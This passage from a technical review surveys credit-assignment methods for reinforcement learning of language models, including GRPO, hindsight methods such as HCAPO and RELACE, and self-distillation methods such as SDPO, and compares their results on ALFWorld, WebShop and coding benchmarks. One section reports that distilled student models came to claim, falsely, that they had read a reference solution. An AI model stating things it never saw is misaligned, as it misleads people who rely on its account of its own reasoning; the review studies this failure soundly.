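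η also depends on how likely later steps are to repair or ruin a solution. Suppose mistakes can't be repaired, and each later step has a 1 percent chance of ruining a sound solution. Then η is 0.99, and the same million outcomes reach back more than 1,100 steps.

The barrier is not very serious for credit assignment. The signal fades because later steps repair the bad version or ruin the good one, so the step's real effect on the chance of success fades too. At the limit of 110 steps in Emadi's example, the two versions differ in their chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points, so the step should get almost no credit. The barrier matters much more for a PRM meant to judge correctness, because a false step is still false if the policy later recovers from it.

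Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply in this setting, because C grows exponentially with length. The two results are compatible, because outcomes are enough when the data cover what the new policy will write, but they provide little information about early steps whose effects later steps cancel.

### More rollouts or finer credit

The computation used for finer credit could instead be used for other things, such as sampling more solutions. In the example of 16 solutions, assigning credit to five segments per solution takes 1.44 million tokens, enough for 360 more solutions with ordinary GRPO credit.

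Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems, cut each solution at five evenly spaced points and sampled K continuations from each point to estimate its value. They then added the changes in value to the usual GRPO advantages. With K = 4, continuations made up 91 percent of all generated tokens, as the nK/2 rule predicts. Plain GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens that finer credit used for 50.

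After the same number of updates, finer credit with k = 4 was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GRPO. With the same budget, it was less accurate than GRPO, and the table shows the gap in percentage points over twelve paired runs.

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap in training time is smaller because the model generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. Fewer continuations did better because they added little noise. At k = 4, randomness in the continuations accounted for only 4 percent of the average squared size of the update, so most of the samples were wasted.

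Longer solutions narrowed the gap. With up to 768 tokens per solution and the same training time as GRPO, four continuations per cut scored 3.3 points below GRPO. A single continuation and an adaptation of VinePPO each scored 1.1 points below it, though the single continuation's loss was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the four variants tested beat GRPO.

These results seem to contradict *VinePPO* and Guo and colleagues, who found that finer credit performed better in the same or less time. One difference is that VinePPO makes several updates from each batch, which spreads the compute spent on continuations across them. In small pilot runs by Singh and colleagues, combining repeated updates with training on the continuations raised accuracy with finer credit by 7.7 points for the same number of tokens, while repeated updates lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points.

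The length of training probably also matters. In the main comparison, GRPO used its full token budget in under half an hour on one GPU, and its accuracy was still rising quickly. In Guo and colleagues' much longer runs on a fixed set of easier problems, GRPO's accuracy on new problems levelled off early while its training accuracy kept climbing. Extra rollouts help less at that point, so finer credit could help more. No experiment has yet tested this explanation at equal compute from the start of training to the plateau.

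Singh and colleagues also found that a little extra computation was better used to choose problems the policy was predicted to solve about half the time. With the same number of tokens, this gained 0.8 points on the same model and 1.7 on a smaller one, though ordinary GRPO with a retuned learning rate came within half a point of this method.

Methods that compare existing attempts, such as GiGPO, don't need to run continuations, but they may have very few attempts for each action. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight attempts from one state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. The mean reward is 0.875, so each success gets +0.125 and the failure gets −0.875. Action A's credit averages about −0.02, while B's, based on only one attempt, is +0.125.

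This error is closer to noise than to a bias, which is what Li and colleagues call it. B would have been penalised heavily if its one attempt had failed, and such errors largely cancel over many updates. They can still make training unstable. The share of repeated states with such uneven evidence grew from 9 to 28 percent during training, because a better policy takes its most likely action more often and the others only occasionally.

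Their method, ECPO, pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for the state. It also reduces step credit where the choice of action explains little of the variation in reward (only 2 percent in the example). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised GiGPO's success rate from 87.5 to 92.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 64.6 to 71.9 percent on WebShop. GiGPO alone again did far better than GRPO.

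Adding attempts raised the success rate more than either refinement of the credit. When Li and colleagues doubled the group from four attempts to eight on ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate after 150 updates rose from 71.9 to 87.5 percent. ECPO's correction added about five points at each group size. Doubling the group also roughly doubles the compute needed to generate attempts, while the correction needs almost no extra compute.

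## Estimating credit in hindsight, from the known outcome

A forward estimate averages over what might follow an action, while a hindsight estimate starts from the outcome and works out how likely the policy was to have taken that action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) showed in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that both methods give the same action value.

The link between them is Bayes' rule. Let h(a | s) be the probability that the policy took action a in state s, given that the rollout went on to succeed. With a reward of 0 or 1, V(s) is the chance of success from s and Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking a, so

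h(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Rearranging gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) · h(a | s) / π(a | s)

The hindsight ratio, h/π, is above 1 if the action made success more likely, below 1 if it made success less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

Suppose the policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, the value of the state is V = 0.5.

| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given success | Hindsight ratio | Ratio × V |
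|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last column recovers each action's chance of success.

### What the ratio gains and what it needs

The first theorem in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* averages over every rollout from the state, whichever action it began with. A success that began with B still adds 1.6 to A's total and 0.4 to B's. In ten typical rollouts, five succeed, so A's estimate is 5 × 1.6 / 10 = 0.8. Every rollout therefore contributes to every action's estimate, and the algorithm doesn't have to restart the policy or the environment.

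Exact ratios also reduce noise. If the gradient of A's log-probability has length 1, the update from one rollout has a variance of 0.09 with this method and 0.16 with the usual multiplier, R − V.

Both benefits depend on a good estimate of h, and Bayes' rule adds no information. In the ten rollouts, four of the five successes began with A, so counting gives h = 0.8 and a value of 0.8 for A. But four of A's five rollouts succeeded, which gives the same value directly. Hindsight helps only if a model can learn h from many states and apply it to states it has rarely seen.

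Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that h can be much easier to learn than a model that has to predict states. Learning h is an ordinary classification problem, predicting the action from a state and an outcome, and there are usually far fewer actions than states. They tested the idea on three small artificial tasks. In one, every state in a chain offered a shortcut to the goal. Even when the policy rarely took the shortcut, hindsight gave a good estimate of its advantage, because rollouts along the long path also contributed to the estimate. Two years later, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) noted in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the method had still only worked on very simple problems.

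The choice of outcome also matters. Much of the original theory uses a future state as the outcome, rather than success. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proved that the method then reduces to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. All the earlier actions can be inferred from such a state, so h is 1 for those actions and 0 for the others. A finished transcript is such a state because it contains every action.

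Their refinement, counterfactual contribution analysis, uses the reward itself as the outcome, or features that predict it. In a simplified setting, they prove that the estimate becomes less noisy as the outcome carries less information about past actions, provided the outcome still predicts the reward. In their main test, an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples of varying value along a track, and then open a door to a treasure 100 steps from the key. With exact ratios, the new method learned the task almost immediately, while the state-based version barely beat REINFORCE. Part of this gain came from separating the treasure's reward from the apples' rewards, which isn't needed when a language model gets only one reward. Meulemans and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate model of h can bias the update.

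### HCAPO: putting the outcome in the prompt

A language agent's actions are pieces of text, so a classifier can't list them all. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore use the policy itself to estimate h. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a final reward R.
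2. For each turn, the algorithm adds the final state to the prompt and computes the probability that the same model now gives to the action it took. The score is the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities, raised to the power 1/5 to reduce the differences between actions.
3. The algorithm divides each score by the mean score of all turns in that attempt and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is its estimate of the hindsight ratio.
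4. It multiplies the ratio by the discounted reward, 0.95^(T−t) · R, and normalises the products across the group. It then sets negative values in successful attempts to zero and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

HCAPO only rescores actions that the policy has already taken, although Zhang's survey describes the model as generating alternative continuations for each turn. Rescoring is much faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens of an action at once. Rescoring took 8.3% of training time.

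With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and 73.8 percent on WebShop, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 percent for GRPO. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO scores from the GiGPO paper. GiGPO itself scored 90.8 and 72.8 percent in the same comparison. HCAPO also needed fewer turns per attempt on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

The discount may explain some of these gains. Over ten turns it lowers the reward by 40 percent (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), while the clipped ratio can change it by at most 20 percent. Success on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 79.7 to 87.0 percent as the weight of the hindsight term increased from 0.2 to 1. That experiment varied the ratio and the discount together, so it can't separate their effects.

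### Counting an action's effect twice

HCAPO also departs from the 2019 theorem. The theorem averages over all rollouts from a state, but HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the return of a rollout that took the action. That return already reflects the action's effect, so HCAPO counts it twice. In the two-action example, A's rollouts succeed 80% of the time, so its average score is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, which is too high to be a probability of success. B's average score is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

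In general, this calculation gives Q²/V instead of Q. Subtracting the mean score leaves +0.6 for A and −0.6 for B, twice their true advantages. With two equally likely actions, the error only makes the update larger, but with more actions it can change the sign. If three equally likely actions succeed 95, 60 and 10 percent of the time, the middle one has a true advantage of +0.05, but this calculation gives it −0.12.

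HCAPO reduces this problem by clipping the ratios. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, the scores for A and B become 0.96 and 0.16, or +0.4 and −0.4 after subtracting the mean.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* contains a formula for rollouts that did take the action:

A(s, a) = average of (1 − π/h) · R

For action A, the factor is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and multiplying by its 80% success rate gives the correct advantage of +0.3. For B, the factor is −1.5, which gives −0.3. The formula requires every action to have some chance of producing every possible return. An action that never succeeds always has R = 0, so the formula gives it an advantage of 0 instead of −V. Meulemans and colleagues found this version biased in many environments, even with the exact h.

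### RELACE: scoring the action with and without the outcome

A more serious problem with HCAPO is that it never computes the denominator of the ratio, π(a | s). Instead, it uses the attempt's mean hindsight score, which averages over different actions in different states. An action that was obvious even without hindsight therefore gets a high ratio.

Suppose an attempt has two actions. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9 whether or not it sees the outcome. Seeing the outcome raises the second action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The true ratios of the probability with the outcome to the probability without it are therefore 1 for the first action and 3 for the second. HCAPO gives them 1.11 and 0.89, which reverses their order.

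*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects this by scoring each action twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt. It divides one score by the other, divides that ratio by the attempt's mean ratio, clips the result and multiplies it by the discounted reward. Like GiGPO, it compares these products among actions taken from the same state.

On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. Weighting its returns by the hindsight score alone raised this to 75.8 percent, and the full method, which adds the missing denominator, reached 79.4 percent. That last gain of 3.6 points is only slightly larger than the 2.7-point standard deviation between RELACE's training runs. When the method weighted an action's own return but not the returns it was compared with, success peaked at 60.9 percent.

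RELACE still multiplies the ratio by the return of a rollout that took the action, so it also counts the effect twice. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that the theorem averages over rollouts with any first action and does not make their estimate unbiased. They describe their weights as measures of relevance, not causal contribution.

### GraphHCA: the ratio from forward values

If an action fully determines the next state s′, the chance of success after the action is V(s′). The hindsight ratio is then

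h(a | s) / π(a | s) = V(s′) / V(s)

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid estimating h. Hindsight and forward estimation then differ only in whether they take the ratio or the difference of two values.

Like GRAFT, GraphHCA merges a group of attempts into one graph and averages the values of the states that followed each state, but it multiplies each average by 0.95. An action's credit is log V(s′) − log V(s), with values floored at 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. These credits telescope, like any difference of potentials, until the method normalises them among actions from the same state. Because the logarithm preserves order, GraphHCA ranks those actions by their forward value, V(s′).

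With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GraphHCA reached 95.7 percent success, compared with 91.0 percent for GraphGPO, which scores states by the shortest known path to the goal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average over next states with the maximum, which ranks states as GraphGPO does, success fell to 90.1 percent. This is good evidence for averaging over outcomes instead of using only the best one. On WebShop, GraphHCA and GraphGPO tied at 81.3 percent. Computing the credit took 0.062 percent of each iteration's time.

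The shortcut fails when the environment is random. In the earlier package example, the install command raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 on average, so its hindsight ratio is 1.2. GraphHCA's formula would give it 1.4 if the download worked and 0.4 if it failed, so the credit would again depend on luck.

### TriGRPO: trying the successful action elsewhere

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, replace the ratio with an experiment. Their method, TriGRPO, stores successful attempts as they finish. When another attempt at the same task reaches a matching state but chooses a different action, TriGRPO creates a second branch from that state, starting with the successful attempt's action. The policy then continues the branch on its own.

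They prove that replacing the policy's action with one drawn from its successes raises the chance of success by Var(Q)/V on average. In the two-action example, this is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. A stored success came from A with probability 0.8 and from B with probability 0.2, so copying its action succeeds 68% of the time instead of 50%. The proof requires the two states to match in everything that affects the outcome, including the number of turns left.

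The difference between the branch's reward and the original attempt's measures the effect of the inserted action. However, TriGRPO applies this difference to the turns that the policy chose after that action, and trains the inserted action itself by imitation. It also compares the rewards of ordinary attempts with past rewards on the same task and similar tasks, so a group in which every attempt fails can still produce an update.

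On ALFWorld, TriGRPO reached 88.3, 93.8 and 93.8 percent with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best competing method scored 86.7, 87.6 and 91.0 percent. Tree-GRPO, which branches at random, scored 77.3 percent with each of the two larger models. With the 3-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO also used 16 percent fewer tokens than GRPO to reach its best score. These results also reflect better exploration and imitation, so they don't isolate the value of better credit.

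TriGRPO's lead over GiGPO was smaller on questions that require several searches, with scores of 26.6 percent against 25.1 with the smallest model and 38.3 against 37.6 with the 3-billion-parameter model.

The next table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-7B, each next to the GRPO score from the same paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
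| HCAPO | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 73.4 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 83.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| TriGRPO | 77.6 | 93.8 | – | – |

GRPO's scores vary more between papers than those of the hindsight methods. Two of the papers report a higher WebShop score for GRPO than HCAPO's 73.8 percent, so HCAPO's gain there may come from a weak baseline. Its gain on ALFWorld is more reliable, because its score of 91.4 percent is well above all three GRPO scores.

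### Does hindsight reward luck?

Suppose a software agent has time to inspect only one of two files, and the evidence so far suggests that the bug is in file A with probability 0.9. In one attempt, the agent opens file B and finds the bug. In another, it opens A and doesn't find it. A judge who knows where the bug was could easily praise the first choice and criticise the second, even though the second was better given the evidence the agent had.

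Zhang objects to HCAPO, arguing that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from contribution. He also distinguishes bad decisions from decisions made without crucial information, and from sensible but unsuccessful attempts to gather information. Most credit assignment methods ignore these distinctions.

The exact hindsight ratio largely avoids the problem if the only outcome it uses is success. Suppose the policy opens each file half the time. It opened A in 90% of all successes, so h is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, regardless of where the bug was in a particular attempt. The table compares each kind of attempt's multiplier under the 2019 formula with the usual R − V.

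| Attempt | (1 − π/h) · R | R − V |
|---|---|---|
| Opens A, finds the bug | +0.44 | +0.5 |
| Opens A, bug is in B | 0 | −0.5 |
| Opens B, finds the bug | −4 | +0.5 |
| Opens B, bug is in A | 0 | −0.5 |

Estimating credit in hindsight heavily penalizes a lucky guess but doesn't penalize a sensible choice that turned out badly. Ordinary outcome training assigns the wrong credit to both in a single rollout, although its average over many rollouts is correct. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach as crediting an action with whatever happens after it.

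This argument is a weaker defence of HCAPO and RELACE because their prompts contain the final state, not just the fact of success. If that state shows that the bug was in B, the model will probably rate opening B as more plausible. Exploration has the same problem, since an agent looking for a mug may have to open several cupboards, but this looks pointless to a model that has been shown where the mug was. The exact ratio would credit a useful search because the chance of success includes what the agent does with the information it finds. However, WebShop attempts under HCAPO were more successful as well as shorter, so most of the missing turns were probably unnecessary.

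Mesnard and colleagues propose using hindsight to measure the luck and remove it. Suppose a package server fails during some attempts, and the policy succeeds 10% of the time when the server is down and 60% when it is up. Comparing the result of an attempt during an outage with 0.1, instead of with the overall average, avoids blaming the agent for the outage. To avoid bias, the information about the future must not reveal which action the agent took, so an outage that the agent caused could not be used in this way.

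Forward methods can also credit the wrong choice when a hidden fact stays the same across all attempts at a task. If the bug is in B, every attempt in a GRPO group faces the same bug, and so does every continuation from a saved copy of the environment. Comparing their outcomes will therefore favour opening B. The policy can learn that A was the better choice only from other tasks with similar evidence.

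### Forward and hindsight estimates compared

| Method | Extra cost | Noise | Main source of bias | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh continuations (VinePPO) | 90 tokens per original token, with 20 steps and 9 continuations | High when success is uncertain | Imperfectly restored states | At every step |
| Shared states (GiGPO, GraphHCA) | Well under 1% of training time | High for rarely tried actions | States that only look identical | None |
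| Outcome in the prompt (HCAPO, RELACE) | One or two scoring passes (8.3% of HCAPO's training time) | Little in the ratio, but the noise in R remains | The model's use of the outcome, and double counting | None |
| Branches from successes (TriGRPO) | One continuation per branch | High, with one pair of rewards per comparison | Mismatched states | At matched states |

More rollouts don't correct a scoring model's errors, just as they don't correct a critic's. HCAPO and RELACE assume that a model responds to an outcome in its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Tan and colleagues concede that prompts containing the outcome differ from those the policy normally sees, and that small models may reason poorly about them. Neither team checked its scores against success rates from restored states, which would have been possible in a simulated environment like ALFWorld.

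Putting the outcome in the prompt is therefore most attractive where nobody can restore the environment and states seldom recur, as on live websites. It can't credit steps in failed attempts, because the ratio multiplies a reward of zero, but GraphHCA and GraphGPO can credit good steps in some of them.

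## Token-level credit from a model that has seen the feedback

On-policy self-distillation credits each token with the change in its probability after the model sees the feedback. It doesn't multiply this change by the reward, so unlike HCAPO and RELACE, it can credit steps in failed attempts. The prompt can also contain more than the final state, such as an error message, a failed test or the correct answer.

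Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, present a method named Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at a task, and the environment returns feedback on each.
2. The algorithm builds a second prompt from the task and the feedback f, which can be the environment's output, a successful attempt from the same group, or both.
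3. The same model computes the probability of each token in the original attempt after this second prompt. In this role it is the teacher, and without the feedback it is the student.
4. The credit for a token is log π(aₜ | sₜ, f) − log π(aₜ | sₜ). Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

SDPO computes this credit for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, including tokens the policy didn't sample, so an update can also make a correction more likely even if no attempt contained it. The teacher generates no text, so the extra computation is one scoring pass.

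In one example, the task was to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gave a lower probability to the part of the range that includes n, while the probabilities of most other tokens stayed almost the same.

### What the credits add up to

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show that these credits also divide up a total. Suppose the model is consistent, meaning that its probabilities with and without feedback come from a single joint distribution over attempts and feedback. Bayes' rule then gives

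log π(aₜ | sₜ, f) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) = log P(f | sₜ₊₁) − log P(f | sₜ)

where P(f | s) is the probability of receiving feedback f after prefix s, according to that joint distribution. The sum over an attempt telescopes to log P(f | whole attempt) − log P(f | s₁), which is how much more likely the attempt makes the feedback. If the feedback is simply "correct", P(f | s) is the model's estimate of V(s), and each credit is a change in log V, as in GraphHCA.

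If the feedback is "wrong", the same formula rewards mistakes. This table applies the formula to the earlier incorrect four-step solution, in which step 3 gets the average wrong.

| Step | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after | Credit given "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.22 |

The credits add up to log(1/0.5) = 0.69, and the mistake gets the most. SDPO avoids this with a prompt that presents the feedback as a comment on an earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution. Its credit for failed attempts therefore depends on the model following that instruction, which the derivation doesn't cover.

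In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a version without the sign problem. It uses the log of the ratio between a token's probability given success and its probability given failure. For a consistent model, this equals the change in the log-odds of success when the token is added.

Whether real models are consistent is largely untested. Shen and colleagues checked only the final letter of multiple-choice answers. They tested whether a model's ordinary probabilities for the four letters were a weighted average of its probabilities when the prompt named each letter in turn as correct. This held for all 100 problems with Qwen3-8B and for 80 of 100 with OLMo-3-7B. But a model that just repeats the letter in its prompt would pass with almost any ordinary probabilities, so the result is little evidence about the reasoning before the answer.

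Other evidence also suggests inconsistency. If a model were consistent and predicted feedback accurately, its credits would average zero or more when each attempt is paired with its own feedback. Nguyen and colleagues used a judge's explanations as feedback and found negative averages: −0.033 per token for correct solutions and −0.050 per token for incorrect ones.

In practice, the teacher also differs slightly from the student because Hübotter and colleagues use a slowly updated average of past versions of the policy as the teacher. This adds a difference unrelated to the feedback. They accept it because training with the current policy as its own teacher eventually broke down. That setup reached at most 36.1 percent accuracy on programming problems, compared with 49.3 percent with the averaged teacher.

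### SDPO compared with GRPO

The main test used 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with failed tests and runtime errors as feedback. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts.

Finer credit explains only part of this gain. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's credits over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even when credit did not vary between tokens.

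On science questions and tool use, the environment returned only a reward, so SDPO used a successful attempt from the group as feedback for the failed ones. SDPO averaged about 70 percent and GRPO 67 percent over two models and five tasks. Much of the difference came from chemistry with OLMo-3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0 percent and GRPO 56.7 percent. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

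SDPO relies on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues trained on nine very hard problems one at a time, using only the feedback from failed attempts until one succeeded. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling from the original model.

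### Letting the reward set the sign

The final reward doesn't appear in SDPO's credit, so a token that the teacher favours gets positive credit even if the attempt fails. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, propose RLSD, which lets the teacher change the size of each update but not its sign. It multiplies the GRPO advantage A by a weight:

wₜ = [π(aₜ | sₜ, f) / π(aₜ | sₜ)]^sign(A)

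The feedback f here is the correct final answer. RLSD clips the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, then averages it with 1. If a failed attempt has A = −1, and seeing the answer halves one token's probability and doubles another's, equal averaging gives the first token −1.1 and the second −0.9. RLSD therefore still penalises a correct step in a failed attempt, and it provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

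On five image-reasoning benchmarks, RLSD averaged 56.2 percent, compared with 53.9 for GRPO and 52.7 for SDPO. The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large, given that the teacher could alter each token's credit by at most 10 percent at the start of training and its influence faded to zero over the first 50 of 200 updates.

Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H2SD*, did not find the same advantage in tests on logic puzzles and mathematics that used hints instead of final answers as the feedback. RLSD averaged 35.8 percent and GRPO 36.6 percent with a 30-billion-parameter model, and 25.1 and 27.2 percent with a 14-billion-parameter one.

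The paper's own method, H²SD, treats successful and failed attempts differently. For a successful attempt, it uses RLSD's weights, with a teacher prompt that contains the attempt and an instruction to rephrase it. For a failed attempt, it trains the policy to match a teacher whose prompt contains a hint written by a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6. H²SD averaged 50.1 and 36.5 percent with the two models. Most of its gain over GRPO came from puzzles. With the larger model, it solved 62.5 percent of Sudoku puzzles, compared with GRPO's 21.5 percent, but it was only 0.7 points ahead on mathematics. Ordinary self-distillation with the same hints averaged less than GRPO, so the hints alone don't explain the result.

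Two other methods keep the reward in different ways. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) trains on the outcome reward and the full distillation loss together. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) first fixes the sign and total of each step's credit, then uses the teacher only to divide that total among the step's tokens.

### Credit for text that would fit any problem

A token can make the feedback more likely without helping to solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found that in one programming solution, `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

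A correction called CREDIT scores the same attempt and feedback a second time with an unrelated problem in the prompt. It subtracts a tenth of each token's log-probability under that prompt, so text that would be likely for any problem gets less credit. This added about 1 percent to training time.

On science and tool-use tasks, CREDIT averaged 67.0 percent with Qwen3-8B, compared with 66.0 percent for SDPO, and 68.2 percent with OLMo-3-7B, compared with 63.8 percent. Much of OLMo's gain came from biology, where the margin of error was about 11 points. Larger subtractions worsened results on programming problems.

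Experiments with unsuitable solutions also suggest that much of the benefit is generic. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ichihara and colleagues in which self-distillation kept much of its gain when the model saw a worked solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, used solutions from a larger model and found that their correctness mostly didn't matter. If the credit mainly marked which steps were right, incorrect solutions should have reduced the gain much more.

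### Feedback that doesn't match the attempt

A reference solution often solves the problem differently from the policy's attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a teacher with such a solution in its prompt gave negative credit to almost every token of a fully correct attempt because the notation and phrasing differed.

A critique replaced the reference solution, copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting the first wrong one. Correct steps then got positive credit, and credit near the error was sharply negative. Accuracy was 35.8 percent with the critique, 30.6 percent with the reference solution and 19.7 percent with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the scores come from each method's best checkpoint. When the critique labeled a step correct without copying it, the step got negative credit again, so the credit partly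 measures copied wording.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, found that with a reference solution in the prompt, credit was about the same at known errors in wrong solutions as in the correct text before them. They argue that finding an error requires comparing the wrong solution with the reference, which a model can do by writing a critique but not by scoring tokens.

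Critiques from GPT-5.2 made the credit clearly negative at the errors, but GPT-5.2 pointed to a place near a known error in only 57 to 67 percent of wrong solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, critiquing its own solutions, did so in about 20 percent, and its critiques changed the credit very little, so this fix needs a capable critic.

Poor token-level credit can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with five versions of the score that contrasts helpful and misleading explanations. The resulting models scored between 24.2 and 33.9 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while the model trained with GRPO scored 64.2 percent. The average token score was no better than chance at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones, although a judge model with the same information picked the better solution about 94 percent of the time.

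On multiple-choice biology questions, a different score did separate right from wrong attempts, and training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27 to 28 points. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing for this separation before training. The test is a sensible minimum because true advantages add up to R − V(s₁), which is always higher for a success than for a failure on the same problem. But a score can pass the test by reacting only to the final answer, which is easy when the teacher's prompt names the correct letter.

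Raw failure messages can also contain too little information. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO became much weaker with one attempt per task, when no other attempt could supply a solution. The paper's method, RESD, has the model explain each failure in writing and keep a list of lessons for later tasks. On programs in an unfamiliar language, RESD reached 35.8 percent accuracy, compared with 0.6 percent for a version of SDPO.

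To train agents, Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, 2026) also train the model to predict the environment's response to each action. This fits the derivation above, in which a token's credit is a change in the predicted probability of the feedback. With Qwen3-8B, their method beat SDPO by 6.4 points on simulated customer service and by 10.7 points on tasks in simulated apps. It also beat GRPO, by 4.1 and 3.6 points respectively, without using rewards.

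### Acting on information the policy won't have

A teacher with the solution in its prompt can take steps that make sense only with that solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue its own failed attempts from partway through. The model reached the right answer 77 percent of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37 percent without it.

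Yang and colleagues found that student models can learn to write as if they had information that is missing from their prompts. After self-distillation on reference solutions, one model wrote "the reference solution says 'No'" when its prompt contained no reference solution. Mentions of an unseen solution became more common during training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell.

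Yang and colleagues prove that the student can't fully match a teacher that sees the reference solution. Suppose two methods are equally common in reference solutions, and the teacher chooses the one in its prompt 90 percent of the time. The student can't see the reference solution, so its best match is to choose each method half the time, which leaves a gap that no training can remove. This gap doesn't change the average update, so the proof alone doesn't explain the falling accuracy. Yang and colleagues think noise in individual updates gradually teaches the student to guess the reference solution from the problem.

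*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes that feedback is safe if the student could work out the same information when the student is used, and harmful if the student would have to memorise it. Under this rule, a division-by-zero error is safe feedback because its cause is visible in the code, while a bare final answer is closer to harmful.

A teacher that already has the answer also has little need to check its work. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that training on it can suppress verification and self-correction. SDPO's answers averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's. Accuracy usually rose in those tests, so much of the missing text was probably unnecessary, but harder problems may need more checking.

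*TISD* (2026) inserts one token that the teacher prefers and lets the student write the rest. The teacher's later predictions then apply to text the student wrote after the correction, rather than the remainder of a failed attempt.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Ordinary on-policy distillation uses a separate, usually larger model as the teacher. The teacher and student get the same prompt, and a token's credit is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The credits for an attempt add up to the same difference for the whole attempt. They therefore measure agreement with the teacher and don't depend on the final reward.

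Because the teacher has no hidden information, the student can in principle match it. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between them shrank steadily in this setting, but stopped shrinking early in self-distillation. However, this method requires running a larger model and having access to its token probabilities, and the two models normally need to share a vocabulary. The most capable models may also have no stronger teacher to learn from.

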